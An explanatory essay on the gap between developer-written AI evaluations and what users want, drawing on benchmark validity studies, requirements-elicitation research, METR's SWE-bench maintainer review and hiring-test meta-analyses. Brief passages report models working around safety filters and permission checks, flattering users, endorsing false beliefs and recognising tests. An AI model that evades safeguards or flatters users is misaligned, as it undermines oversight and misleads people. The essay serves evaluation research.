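# Why evaluations written by AI developers miss what users want

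## What AI evaluations are for and how they can miss users' goals

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and using a fixed rule to judge whether the output is a success. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run large sets of these tests before they release a new model. They write many of the questions and scoring rules themselves and take others from academic researchers.

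In a developer-written evaluation, the people who build or study a model choose the tasks and scoring rules. Users' goals may differ from what they literally ask for. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to write to their landlord about a broken boiler usually wants the boiler fixed. It is an open, largely empirical question how well developers' tests predict what a model will do for such users and how much they measure what those users care about.

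### Tasks, conditions and a scoring rule

GSM8K is a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems. A model reads a word problem and gives a short answer, a program checks whether the answer exactly matches the stored one, and researchers report the share of matches as a measure of "multi-step mathematical reasoning". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to separate the task, the scoring rule and the claim based on the score. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are published tests that many groups use to compare models. In 43.3% of them, the benchmark's creators wrote at least some of the tasks by hand, and 42.6% reused material from earlier benchmarks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Scoring relied at least partly on exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks and on human ratings in 13.0%.

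A model's score on a task also depends on the test conditions, such as how the prompt is worded, which tools the model has, how many attempts it gets, and whether anyone answers its questions. These conditions matter most for agents, which are models that act over many steps by running software. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out that a test of an agent always measures the model together with the software wrapped around it.

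### How scores feed release decisions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how test scores inform release decisions. The company ran most of the tests in-house and compared the results with risk thresholds set in advance. On two long virology tasks, for example, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. These scores and expert testers' ratings supported the judgement that the model might meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic therefore put filters on the general version and kept the version with looser safeguards for vetted customers. Outside testers also contributed to the launch decision.

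Developers check ordinary quality in similar ways. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, lists the checks OpenAI described: automated tests, spot checks by experts, safety tests, and A/B tests, which compare results from two groups of users given different versions. Before one update that turned out to flatter users, OpenAI found that its automated tests "generally looked good".

All this assumes that scores carry over into use. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, concludes that test results before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". It gives three reasons: many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they name, benchmark scores are a poor guide to behaviour in real settings, and no set of tests can anticipate every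 way a model might fail. In one study it cites, researchers trained language models further so that they sounded warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals. The review's evidence stops before December 2025, and models have become much more capable since, so its figures on what AI can do are out of date. The evaluation gap may remain, however, because a stronger model could also get worse in ways that benchmarks do not detect.

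### Predicting behaviour and measuring what users want

"Usefulness in the real world" combines two questions that are better kept separate: whether a test predicts how the model will behave in use, and whether the test measures what users want from the model.

A test can predict how a product will perform in use without measuring what users want, or measure what users want and still predict poorly. Suppose a company sells a tax assistant to small businesses and tests how many of its answers stay under 200 words. The share may well be the same in the test and in use, which makes the prediction nearly perfect, but customers did not buy the product for short answers. Now suppose customers write the scoring rule, and it rewards what they want, a return that the tax office accepts. If the company applies this rule only to tidy sample cases with every figure filled in, the test measures the right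 outcome but may still give a badly wrong forecast. More realistic tasks can improve a poor forecast, but they cannot fix a test that measures the wrong outcome.

AI researchers have borrowed terms for these problems from psychology and education research. A *criterion* is the real-world outcome that a test should predict. For the tax assistant, it could be the share of customers whose returns the tax office accepts. *Predictive validity* is how closely test scores match the criterion measured later, often expressed as a correlation. It would be high if, across ten versions of the assistant, those with better scores later had a larger share of returns accepted. *Content validity* is how well the tasks in a test represent the tasks of actual use. A test made up of legal questions has low content validity if half the customers ask for letters. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures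 the quality it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice test of "tax reasoning" lacks it if the wording of the options gives the answers away.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames the predictive question for AI as whether a score predicts performance in deployment. This framing does not specify who defines "performance", and a developer can choose a criterion that users would not recognise.

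*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test's validity depends partly on the claim someone draws from the score. In the paper's example, a system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is decent evidence that it can also solve textbook linear algebra problems, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. So a test that provides little evidence about users may still be good for a narrower purpose.

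Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered some evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. They counted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the tasks came from real programming. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, compared how tests that supposedly measure the same concept rank the same models. For safety benchmarks, the rankings often agreed only weakly. If two tests of "bias" rank models differently, either one of them is mislabelled or the label covers several different things, so a buyer can't rely on the label alone to know what a test measures.

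### Three ways to miss

A developer-written test can miss users' goals through the wrong tasks, the wrong conditions or the wrong standard of success.

When evaluations test the wrong tasks, they often test convenient ones. Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their questions from datasets already at hand, and another 27.0% took some of their questions this way. They give the example of an exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it is little evidence of how well the model does sums with awkward numbers. The scoring method also influences which tasks are tested. Anthropic advises developers to mirror the real distribution of tasks, and in the same list to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few graded by hand. The two can conflict, because much of what users ask for is hard to grade automatically.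 *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that the decision to automate pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score.

Even when developers choose the right tasks, they may test models under conditions that users never encounter. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the standing safety instructions it receives on the company's public website than without them. Bengio and colleagues note that programming tests tend to leave out the incomplete information and limited resources of real projects. Developers may also tune prompts to find the most a model can do, rather than what it does in ordinary use, and some models can recognise that they are being tested.

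A wrong standard of success is harder to spot because the rest of the test may look realistic. Anthropic describes a simulated customer-service task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the scoring rule marked it as a failure. Whether that was a mistake depends on whose goal counts, and an airline might agree with the score. Often nobody has made that choice deliberately, because the people who write the test don't know about some of what users need.

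Evaluation errors can also make a model's score too low. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. Anthropic then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%.

### A worked example

Return to the tax assistant, and suppose that its developers test it on legal questions only. It answers 90% of them correctly. After launch, half of the real requests turn out to be for letters, to the tax office or to a client, and the assistant writes a good letter 60% of the time. To find the expected success rate, multiply each kind of request's share of the total by the success rate on it, then add the results:

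0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

The test was accurate about legal questions. The figure of 90% was wrong only as a forecast for the product.

The 75% figure still holds only if every request is complete, as the test questions were. Real customers forget to mention the tax year or a second job. Suppose 40% of requests of each kind lack a fact the assistant needs, and its success rate on those requests falls by half.

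| Kind of request | Share of all requests | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal question, complete | 30% | 90% | 27 points |
| Legal question, incomplete | 20% | 45% | 9 points |
| Letter, complete | 30% | 60% | 18 points |
| Letter, incomplete | 20% | 30% | 6 points |
| All requests | 100% | | 60% |

An assistant that scored 90% before launch now succeeds 60% of the time. The error can also change which product the company picks. A rival model that scores 85% on legal questions and 80% on letters would do worse than the first assistant on the developers' test. In use, with the same penalty for missing facts, it would do better, succeeding 66% of the time.

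Some of these problems are easy to correct. Once the company knows the mix of requests and has a score for letters, it can reweight the existing results. Accounting for missing facts requires a new test, preferably one in which the assistant can ask for them, since a good follow-up question might recover much of the loss. Neither change corrects the standard of success, because every score in the table depends on the grader's idea of a good letter. If the customer wanted the tax office to cancel a penalty, and the office refuses despite a letter that the grader found faultless, then even the 60% score doesn't measure what the customer wanted.

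### The case for developer-written tests

Chowdhury and Kumar argue in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that the industry relies far too heavily on benchmarks, and that systems with impressive scores often perform unevenly in practice. They want tests of particular products, with input from a wide range of users, though they still see a place for benchmarks once it is clear what needs measuring. Their evidence is a handful of anecdotes, and they run organisations that offer the kind of evaluation they recommend.

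Evaluations written by developers are still useful because they can test for failures that are too rare or too severe to wait for. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic saw the model work around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Someone who read 1,000 of those outputs at random would probably find none. Large-scale monitoring caught these cases, but only after the model was in use. In an evaluation, a developer can create situations where the model might do this and run them as often as necessary. Evaluations also let developers measure how often a model would help someone make weapons without waiting for real cases.

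Repeating tests is useful for ordinary tasks too. A model that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), as Anthropic points out, and customers notice the inconsistency. Developers can measure it directly by running one task many times. They can also keep the tasks and scoring fixed and change only the model, so that a difference in scores reflects the model rather than different users. A/B tests make a similar comparison with live traffic, but they take days or weeks and cover only versions that users already have.

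Developers can also run their tests before release, when failures don't harm customers, and the tests cost comparatively little. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose but recommends them when time, expertise or money is short. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that when a technique raises scores on several benchmarks, it also tends to help on new real-world tasks, although high scores do not always bring reliable performance.

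Most of these advantages come from running a fixed test away from live users, no matter who wrote it. If customers wrote the tax assistant's test, or the company assembled it from their past requests, it would be just as repeatable and could still run before the next release. But searching for rare and severe failures depends on specialists, since few customers could write a sound test of whether a model gives dangerous help with virology.

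## Studies of how software teams learn what users need

Software engineers had to deal with unstated needs long before anyone evaluated a chatbot. Before a team builds a system, an analyst usually tries to find out what it should do, which engineers call *requirements elicitation*. The analyst interviews the customer and future users, sometimes watches them work, and turns what they say into a list of requirements. Programmers build from the list and testers check the result against it, so a need missing from the list will probably be missing from the tests too. People who write AI evaluations can miss needs in the same way, and research on elicitation offers some evidence about how this happens.

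Interviews are the most common method. They would be enough if people could list everything they need when an analyst asks, but people can't.

### How a need fails to reach the analyst

Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, follow Gervasi and colleagues in defining *tacit knowledge* as knowledge that a customer has but, for whatever reason, does not pass to the analyst. Similarly, a *tacit need* is something a user requires that the people building the system never hear about. According to *Unknown Knowns* (2011), a one-page paper, customers may hold knowledge back for their own advantage, not see that it matters, try and fail to put it into words, or not realise they have it.

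One customer in Ferrari's interviews, an art historian, wanted software to help match paintings to their painters. He knew the specialised photo libraries he relied on kept many pictures only on paper, but he didn't mention this because he didn't think it was relevant. It came up only because the analyst happened to ask whether the files were .jpg or .tiff.

Analysts can miss a need even when a customer states it, first because they may not understand the words. One customer wanted a phone app to recolour the walls of a room on screen while keeping the shadows. The customer asked for it to work "taking light into account", and the analyst had no idea what that meant. This kind of failure is fairly harmless, because the analyst knows they haven't understood and can ask.

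Once the analyst has interpreted what the customer said, he checks his interpretation against what he already believes about the purpose of the system, the other requirements, the customer's line of work and the likely design. He asks a question if something conflicts, but otherwise accepts the interpretation, even if it is not what the customer meant. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing said that her daughter relaxed when the movement felt new. The analyst took this to mean that the swing should change its speed, which seemed so plausible that he didn't ask about it. Later she described choosing sequences of movements, "three in this direction, two in this direction", and he realised that she wanted changes of direction. If she had not mentioned the sequences, a tester could have confirmed that the swing varied its speed as specified, even though it didn't do what she wanted.

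### What analysts learn from a confusing answer

Ferrari and his colleagues based these distinctions on 34 simulated interviews, in all of which Ferrari played the analyst. The 18 customers brought their own ideas for new products. Eleven were specialists in fields such as medicine and agronomy, and seven were software engineers. From Ferrari's notes and the recordings, the team collected 232 fragments of speech that he had found ambiguous, then judged what each one had revealed.

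Only 4% of the ambiguous fragments from specialists, and 9% of those from software engineers, led to no new knowledge. Of the specialists' fragments, 61% brought out tacit knowledge about their field, while 59% of the engineers' fragments brought out a requirement that the customer had wrongly assumed the analyst understood. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that an ambiguity is often useful during an interview if the analyst notices it and asks about it.

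Their example of a bus app shows why. A customer wanted to know how long he would wait for the next bus and how that time related to the bus's position. The analyst understood the words of the second request but not its purpose, since the waiting time seemed enough for anyone at a bus stop. When the analyst asked, the customer explained that he wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic. If it was stuck, he would find another way to travel, perhaps from another street.

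Suppose a developer had written a test for this app before the analyst asked. The obvious test compares predicted arrival times with actual ones, and an app that is always right to within a minute would get a nearly perfect score. But a user at the stop with a 15-minute wait still wouldn't know whether to leave, and better predictions wouldn't help him. The test would have to check whether the app gives the cause of the delay, and nobody would think to add that without knowing what he planned to do with the answer.

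Sometimes a user has no settled goal for an interviewer to uncover. One doctor asked for software that would identify skin diseases, so that general practitioners would make fewer unnecessary referrals to dermatologists. His examples included patients who had received the wrong drug, and the analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. After hesitating for ten seconds, the doctor decided that the main aim was to help general practitioners recognise when a disease might be severe. He seems to have worked out his goal during the interview, much as people who grade AI answers sometimes revise their criteria while grading.

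Ferrari and colleagues warn readers not to treat their counts as a test of the theory. They developed their categories from the same fragments that they then counted, and they did the judging themselves. The counts also leave out any misreading that the analyst never noticed, since it wouldn't be in his notes. The misreadings classed as undetected, 7% of the fragments from specialists and 1% of those from engineers, are the ones that something later in the conversation exposed. So the study is decent evidence that asking about a confusing remark can reveal a need, but it can't be used to estimate how many needs interviews miss.

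### Which methods and which analysts do better

Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, reviewed experiments comparing ways of eliciting requirements. Interviews were among the most effective, especially structured ones with planned questions. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud, where people describe what they are doing as they do it, tended to do worse. They found no clear effect of the analyst's experience and no clear benefit from intermediate representations, which are models analysts make of the information along the way.

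All this rests on little evidence. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies had not been replicated. In *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, Carrizo, Dieste and López found only four earlier experiments comparing structured and unstructured interviews, too few for a proper statistical synthesis. The experiments took place in laboratories, and their reported limits included a single subject area, a single session, a single interviewee, and people playing roles.

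Experience may have made no clear difference because there are several kinds of experience, and an average over them could easily hide their different effects. Aranda, Dieste and colleagues separated these kinds in *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (2023). They ran 12 quasi-experiments, which compare groups without randomly assigning people to them, with 124 participants in total. Each participant held an open interview and wrote up the results, and the researchers counted the concepts, rules and processes that the participant had got right. Interviewing experience helped, software development experience made no difference, and professional experience had a moderately negative effect. The effects also depended on whether the participant already knew the subject.

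An analyst's knowledge of the customer's field matters especially for AI evaluation, because AI developers often write tests about work they don't do themselves. In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo studied the effect of such knowledge by having postgraduate students do the same kind of interview and write-up on four subjects they knew to different degrees. Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2012), in *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews*, looked more closely at how it helps and hinders. They followed two successive classes, of 31 and 38 final-year students, who were building information systems for real customers. Most of the students also interviewed classmates who played customers from a written script, on subjects such as a university library or a law firm.

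The researchers used questionnaires, reports, interviews and class discussions to collect 239 statements about the effects of knowing the customer's field, 222 positive and 17 negative. The most common benefit by far, mentioned in 107 statements, was that this knowledge helps an analyst ask focused questions. Students also said it gave them a common language with the customer. Those who lacked this knowledge worried that they would miss whole topics without realizing it.

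The 17 negative statements came mainly from students who knew the field. Some of these students had trouble letting go of their own view of what the system should do. Others had skipped questions that seemed trivial. One wrote, "Since I did not ask, I have basically decided the answer for the customer". Students who didn't know the field rarely mentioned this danger, and Hadar and colleagues suggest that they could hardly have imagined it. The counts therefore reflect what students noticed and are weak evidence of which effect does more harm. Like the students who knew the field, a programmer who writes a coding benchmark has a good idea of what to ask but also strong assumptions about what any sensible user would want.

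One possible remedy is to mix analysts who know the customer's field with analysts who don't. Niknafs (2014), in *The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Engineering Activities*, studied such teams in controlled experiments and a case study. He concludes that including someone with a background in computing but no knowledge of the customer's field makes a team more effective, although he describes the experimental results as inconclusive. The members' educational background also mattered.

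Training doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Bano, Zowghi and colleagues observed 110 master's students, in 28 groups, interview an experienced academic who played a business owner. The students had attended lectures and a workshop and had seen a list of common mistakes, but the researchers still recorded 34 kinds of mistake. However, the students were beginners, and each interview lasted only 15 minutes.

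Much of this research comes from a small group of researchers. Dieste is an author of the 2006 review, the critique of the interview experiments, and the studies of experience and domain knowledge, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. I would put most weight on the modest findings that a skilled interviewer with good questions learns more, and that knowing the field brings blind spots as well as advantages.

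### How product teams test what they build

Evidence on prototypes and on watching people work is more limited, and some of the most useful comes from teams that build products on language models. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. The practitioners' products included a legal research tool, a system that writes up medical conversations, and voice controls for cars. Most of the practitioners used other companies' models, so they were testing a whole product for particular users.

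None of the 19 reported running large benchmark suites on their product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Twelve started with "vibe checks," in which they tried the system and judged whether its answers felt right. Fifteen worked with experts in the field, and 17 collected feedback from users. The teams' difficulties mostly began after they had gathered these opinions.

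Part of the trouble was that simple feedback didn't include the user's reasons. A legal research answer can fail in several ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which one occurred. Watching people revealed more. One interviewee, who worked on a voice interface for cars, described sessions in which people thought aloud while using it. Sometimes the system did something only roughly related to the request, and the technical staff would call it a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done just what they wanted. A scoring rule written by the technical staff would have marked that response as a failure.

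This seems to conflict with the 2006 review, where thinking aloud did worse than interviews, but the review compared ways of gathering requirements, whereas the car team was watching people react to a system that already worked. People may find it easier to recognise what they want than to describe it in advance. That is one argument for prototypes, though the evidence for it from the interviews is only anecdotal. Another interviewee deliberately showed colleagues a flawed prototype so that they would see the errors and think about how to deal with them.

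Teams also struggled to agree on what to measure. One interviewee called a meeting and found that the designers and product managers were talking about users' experience, while the AI engineers meant something else. They settled on "groundedness", which is whether the retrieved documents support the system's answer. The product managers could understand it, and it was the option people rejected least. Groundedness is worth having, but a fully grounded answer can still be no use to the person who asked.

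The gap in the paper's title is between having a result and knowing what to do about it, and it affected 17 of the 19. One team gave its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team hadn't noticed this, and couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the instructions, the length of the answers or the flow of the conversation. Teams were often just as unsure what to change after a low score on an automated test, because the prompt, the model and the search system all affect the answer.

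Van der Maden and colleagues relied on what people said they did, and they recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, which probably favoured people who already cared about evaluation. The interviews are also more than a year old, and better models may now avoid many of the errors these teams saw, but designers and engineers can still disagree about what counts as good.

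### Code that passes the tests and fails the review

Software offers an unusually direct way to compare a test with the judgement of the people it is meant to serve. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch, a change to the code, and an automated grader runs tests to see whether the patch works. In practice, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project and decide which changes to merge.

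METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports how maintainers judged patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 problems, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged months or years earlier. They were not told which patches came from a model.

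The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR used 68% as the standard for a full score. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points below their scores from the automated grader, compared with 35 points without it. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

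Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't properly fix the problem, and some broke other parts of the code. The automated tests missed these failures, and a developer could catch more of them by writing better tests for what the software already has to do. Other patches worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The benchmark doesn't score these standards at all. A project may well have written some of them down in its guide for contributors, so those are tacit only in the sense that the tests leave them out.

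From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many more patches passed the automated tests, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from patches that went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Someone choosing between the two models by benchmark score would have expected a larger benefit than maintainers would have seen.

The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches, although their own projects had previously accepted them, so their judgement is not a fixed standard. But they rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready, so much of the disagreement seems to concern finishing touches, on which reasonable maintainers differ.

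METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review, and that better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. However, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the best, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current models.

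Benchmark designers can bring some of these standards into the test. AI Beat (2026) reports that project maintainers wrote the scoring rules for FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours building tasks. This took more than 800 hours of expert time for one kind of work, in a field where experts are easy to identify.

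### Where the comparison with software requirements is weak

An analyst usually interviews a customer who has one product in mind. The developer of a general model has a vast number of users who want unrelated things, so interviewing one reveals little about the rest. Users' interests can also conflict with those of other people involved. The interviewee who worked on legal research said that the employer, the vendor, the users and the technical staff each cared about something different. Better elicitation would reveal these differences but wouldn't resolve them.

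The elicitation experiments also don't measure whether an analyst's work leads to software that people find useful. An analyst who identifies every correct item has still only produced a good description of what users need. Researchers who count correct items must have a list to check against, and somebody must already have put the items on that list into words. The needs that are hardest to express are therefore the least likely to appear in the results.

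Tacit needs do less damage in chatbots than in conventional software because needs that no developer anticipated can still come up during the conversation. A user who dislikes the first draft of a letter can ask for a shorter one, and a good model can ask about a missing fact, as Ferrari did about the bus. This only works if the user notices what is missing, and people often don't, as when they leave important details out of medical chats. A test that supplies one complete request and grades the first answer doesn't measure the effect of these follow-ups or omissions.

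Finally, programmers will probably not implement a requirement that is missing from the specification, but a language model may meet a need that its evaluation omits, because it has learned from so much human work. The developer can't tell from the score whether it does. For example, METR found that the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, which SWE-bench doesn't score.

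## Research on how well hiring tests predict work

Psychologists who study hiring have checked tests against later work for about a century, while research on software requirements seldom makes this kind of check. An employer has much the same problem as a company choosing an AI model, because both must judge months of future work from a short test.

### How researchers check a hiring test

In the most direct study design, an employer tests every applicant and hires some of them. Months later, supervisors rate the people hired, and a researcher correlates those ratings with the test scores. This correlation is the test's *validity coefficient*. It is 1 if ratings rise in a perfectly straight line with scores, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

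Because this takes so long, most researchers use a shortcut called a *concurrent* study. They give the test to the company's existing employees and compare the scores with their current ratings.

Either way, the raw correlation tends to be too low, partly because supervisors often disagree about the same employee. To correct for this, researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Reliability is roughly the correlation between two independent sets of ratings. With a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.32.

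The other reason is *range restriction*. If an employer hires only people with high scores, the low scorers never appear in the data, and the link between scores and work is harder to see. Let r be the correlation among the people hired. Let U be the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among the people hired, with both spreads measured as standard deviations. The estimated correlation for all applicants is then:

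r × U ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Suppose r is 0.25 and the applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out as those of the people hired. The top of the fraction is 0.375 and the bottom is √(1 + 0.0625 × 1.25), or about 1.04, so the corrected correlation is about 0.36. The formula assumes that the relationship between scores and performance is a straight line and that performance varies equally around that line at every score.

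### What a correlation is worth in a decision

An employer with two candidates wants to know how often the one with the better score will turn out to be the better worker. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, the probability is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The difference between two candidates' scores has the same correlation, r, with the difference between their later performance as scores have with performance. When the two differences have the same sign, the better scorer is also the better worker. The probability of this is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is one half when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. For r = 0.42, the arcsine is about 0.433 radians, and dividing by π gives 0.138, so the better scorer is the better worker about 64% of the time.

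A good hiring test helps more when there are more candidates. If the correlation between test scores and job performance (r) is 0.42, the top scorer among five applicants will, on average, perform about half a standard deviation above the average applicant. The top scorer among 100 will perform about one standard deviation above it. A company choosing among a handful of AI models is closer to the case with five applicants.

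### Why the older estimates were too high

For more than two decades, the standard source for estimates of how well hiring tests predict job performance was a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that many of those figures were too high because researchers had overcorrected for range restriction.

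Researchers mistakenly took U from studies in which employers had tested applicants and applied it to all the rest. They did this because calculating U requires applicants' scores, which concurrent studies don't have. About 80% of the studies were concurrent, and the employees in them had usually been hired on some other basis, such as an interview.

The size of the correction depends heavily on whether the employer hired on the test itself or on something else. When an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants, so U, the applicants' spread divided by the hires' spread, is 1.67. When the employer instead hires on an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, Sackett and colleagues calculate that the spread of test scores stays at 90% or more unless the employer is extremely selective, so U is rarely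 above 1.11. One reviewer of the paper asked, "Why didn't you publish this 40 years ago", and Sackett and colleagues admit that they had used the faulty approach themselves and taught it to their students.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up for practitioners, lists the old and new figures side by side. The last column below gives the results of applying the pairwise formula to the revised figures.

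| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Better scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

Validities vary widely around these averages. The middle 80% for structured interviews runs from 0.18 to 0.66, which corresponds to picking the better of two workers between 56% and 73% of the time. Some of this variation probably comes from how carefully each employer designed the interview. The average for structured interviews is therefore only a rough guide to any particular interview, and a published average for coding benchmarks would be a similarly rough guide to any particular benchmark.

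Employers can also combine methods. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of many combinations of common methods and got 0.47 with the revised figures, compared with 0.51 with the older ones. So even the best single test in the table predicts work less well than several used together.

### The critics' reply

The revision has drawn strong objections, mostly about cognitive ability tests. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argue that range restriction in concurrent studies can be severe. They think an employer's overall hiring judgement could plausibly correlate as highly as 0.90 with the test being studied, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not unusual. Leaving out the correction would then make the test look less predictive than it is.

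Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points out that employers can select for ability without using an ability test. They ask for degrees and hold interviews in which quick thinkers do well, and people tend to move into jobs that suit their abilities. He also objects that the revised figure doesn't account for how complex the jobs were, although ability matters more in complex jobs. A small firm can buy a ready-made ability test, but it would have to design a good structured interview itself.

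Much of the dispute is about the size of U, the ratio of the spread of applicants' scores to that of employees' scores, which nobody recorded at the time. Hunter's influential 1983 analysis estimated it by pooling employees from many jobs and treating them as a stand-in for applicants. By this estimate, applicants' scores were 50% more spread out than those of employees in a single job. *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, by Sackett, Berry and colleagues, repeated the analysis on a newer dataset of similar size, about 38,000 people, with an adjustment for the pooling, and found a difference of only 6%. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.25 with Hunter's ratio gives 0.36, while the newer ratio gives 0.26.

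Some direct evidence suggests that the kind of study matters. According to Sackett and colleagues, a 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues said that concurrent and predictive studies find similar validities, except when the employer used the test to hire. Sackett and colleagues were replying to critics who had quoted the sentence without the exception. The uncorrected validity of ability tests was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies that didn't use the test for hiring, and 0.26 in those that did. We would expect this pattern if hiring on the test narrows the range of scores, though other differences between the studies could also produce it.

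Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they lacked the information for one, and they accept that this leaves a modest underestimate in many cases. The argument continues, and several of the critics jointly defended the use of these tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

Newer data point to a still lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 as observed and 0.22 after corrections. Sackett co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check on the 2022 paper, but its studies are newer than the data behind the 1998 figure, which were more than 50 years old. One suggested reason for the decline is that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, so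 supervisors judge more than the quantity and quality of individual output.

Steel and Fariborzi (2024) offer another explanation in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*. They analysed 649 validity coefficients from four periods and found that the coefficients fell steeply. They attribute the fall to education, arguing that as more employers ask for degrees, applicants for a given job become more alike in ability, which leaves smaller differences for a test to measure. They warn that many estimates in the field "have and will eventually age out".

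For an employer making a single hire, the disagreement between the two camps matters less than the argument suggests. Even if the ability test's validity is 0.51, the older and higher estimate, the better scorer of two candidates is the better worker only 67% of the time. If the validity is 0.22, the figure is 57%.

### Comparing only the leading models

Range restriction probably affects AI evaluation too, though this is an inference from the formula, and the hiring studies did not test it. Suppose researchers correlate benchmark scores with users' success rates for only the leading models. These models have similar scores, so the correlation might be only 0.25, and the benchmark would look nearly useless. If scores were three times as spread out across all models, old and new, the correlation for that full group would be about 0.61.

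Both figures would be right, but for different decisions. The 0.61 applies to someone deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model with a new one, and the 0.25 to a buyer choosing between this month's two best models. Correcting the 0.25 upwards would only make that buyer overconfident. A developer who reports that a benchmark "predicts real use" therefore needs to say which models it compared.

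### Best performance and everyday performance

Employers who test people see them at their best. *Maximum performance* is what someone can do for a short time, with full effort, when they know somebody is watching. *Typical performance* is what they do on average over weeks or months. In a large military research project in the 1980s, observers with checklists watched soldiers do set tasks such as repairing a broken radio. Sackett and colleagues regard this as a measure of maximum performance, because most soldiers would try hard briefly while observed.

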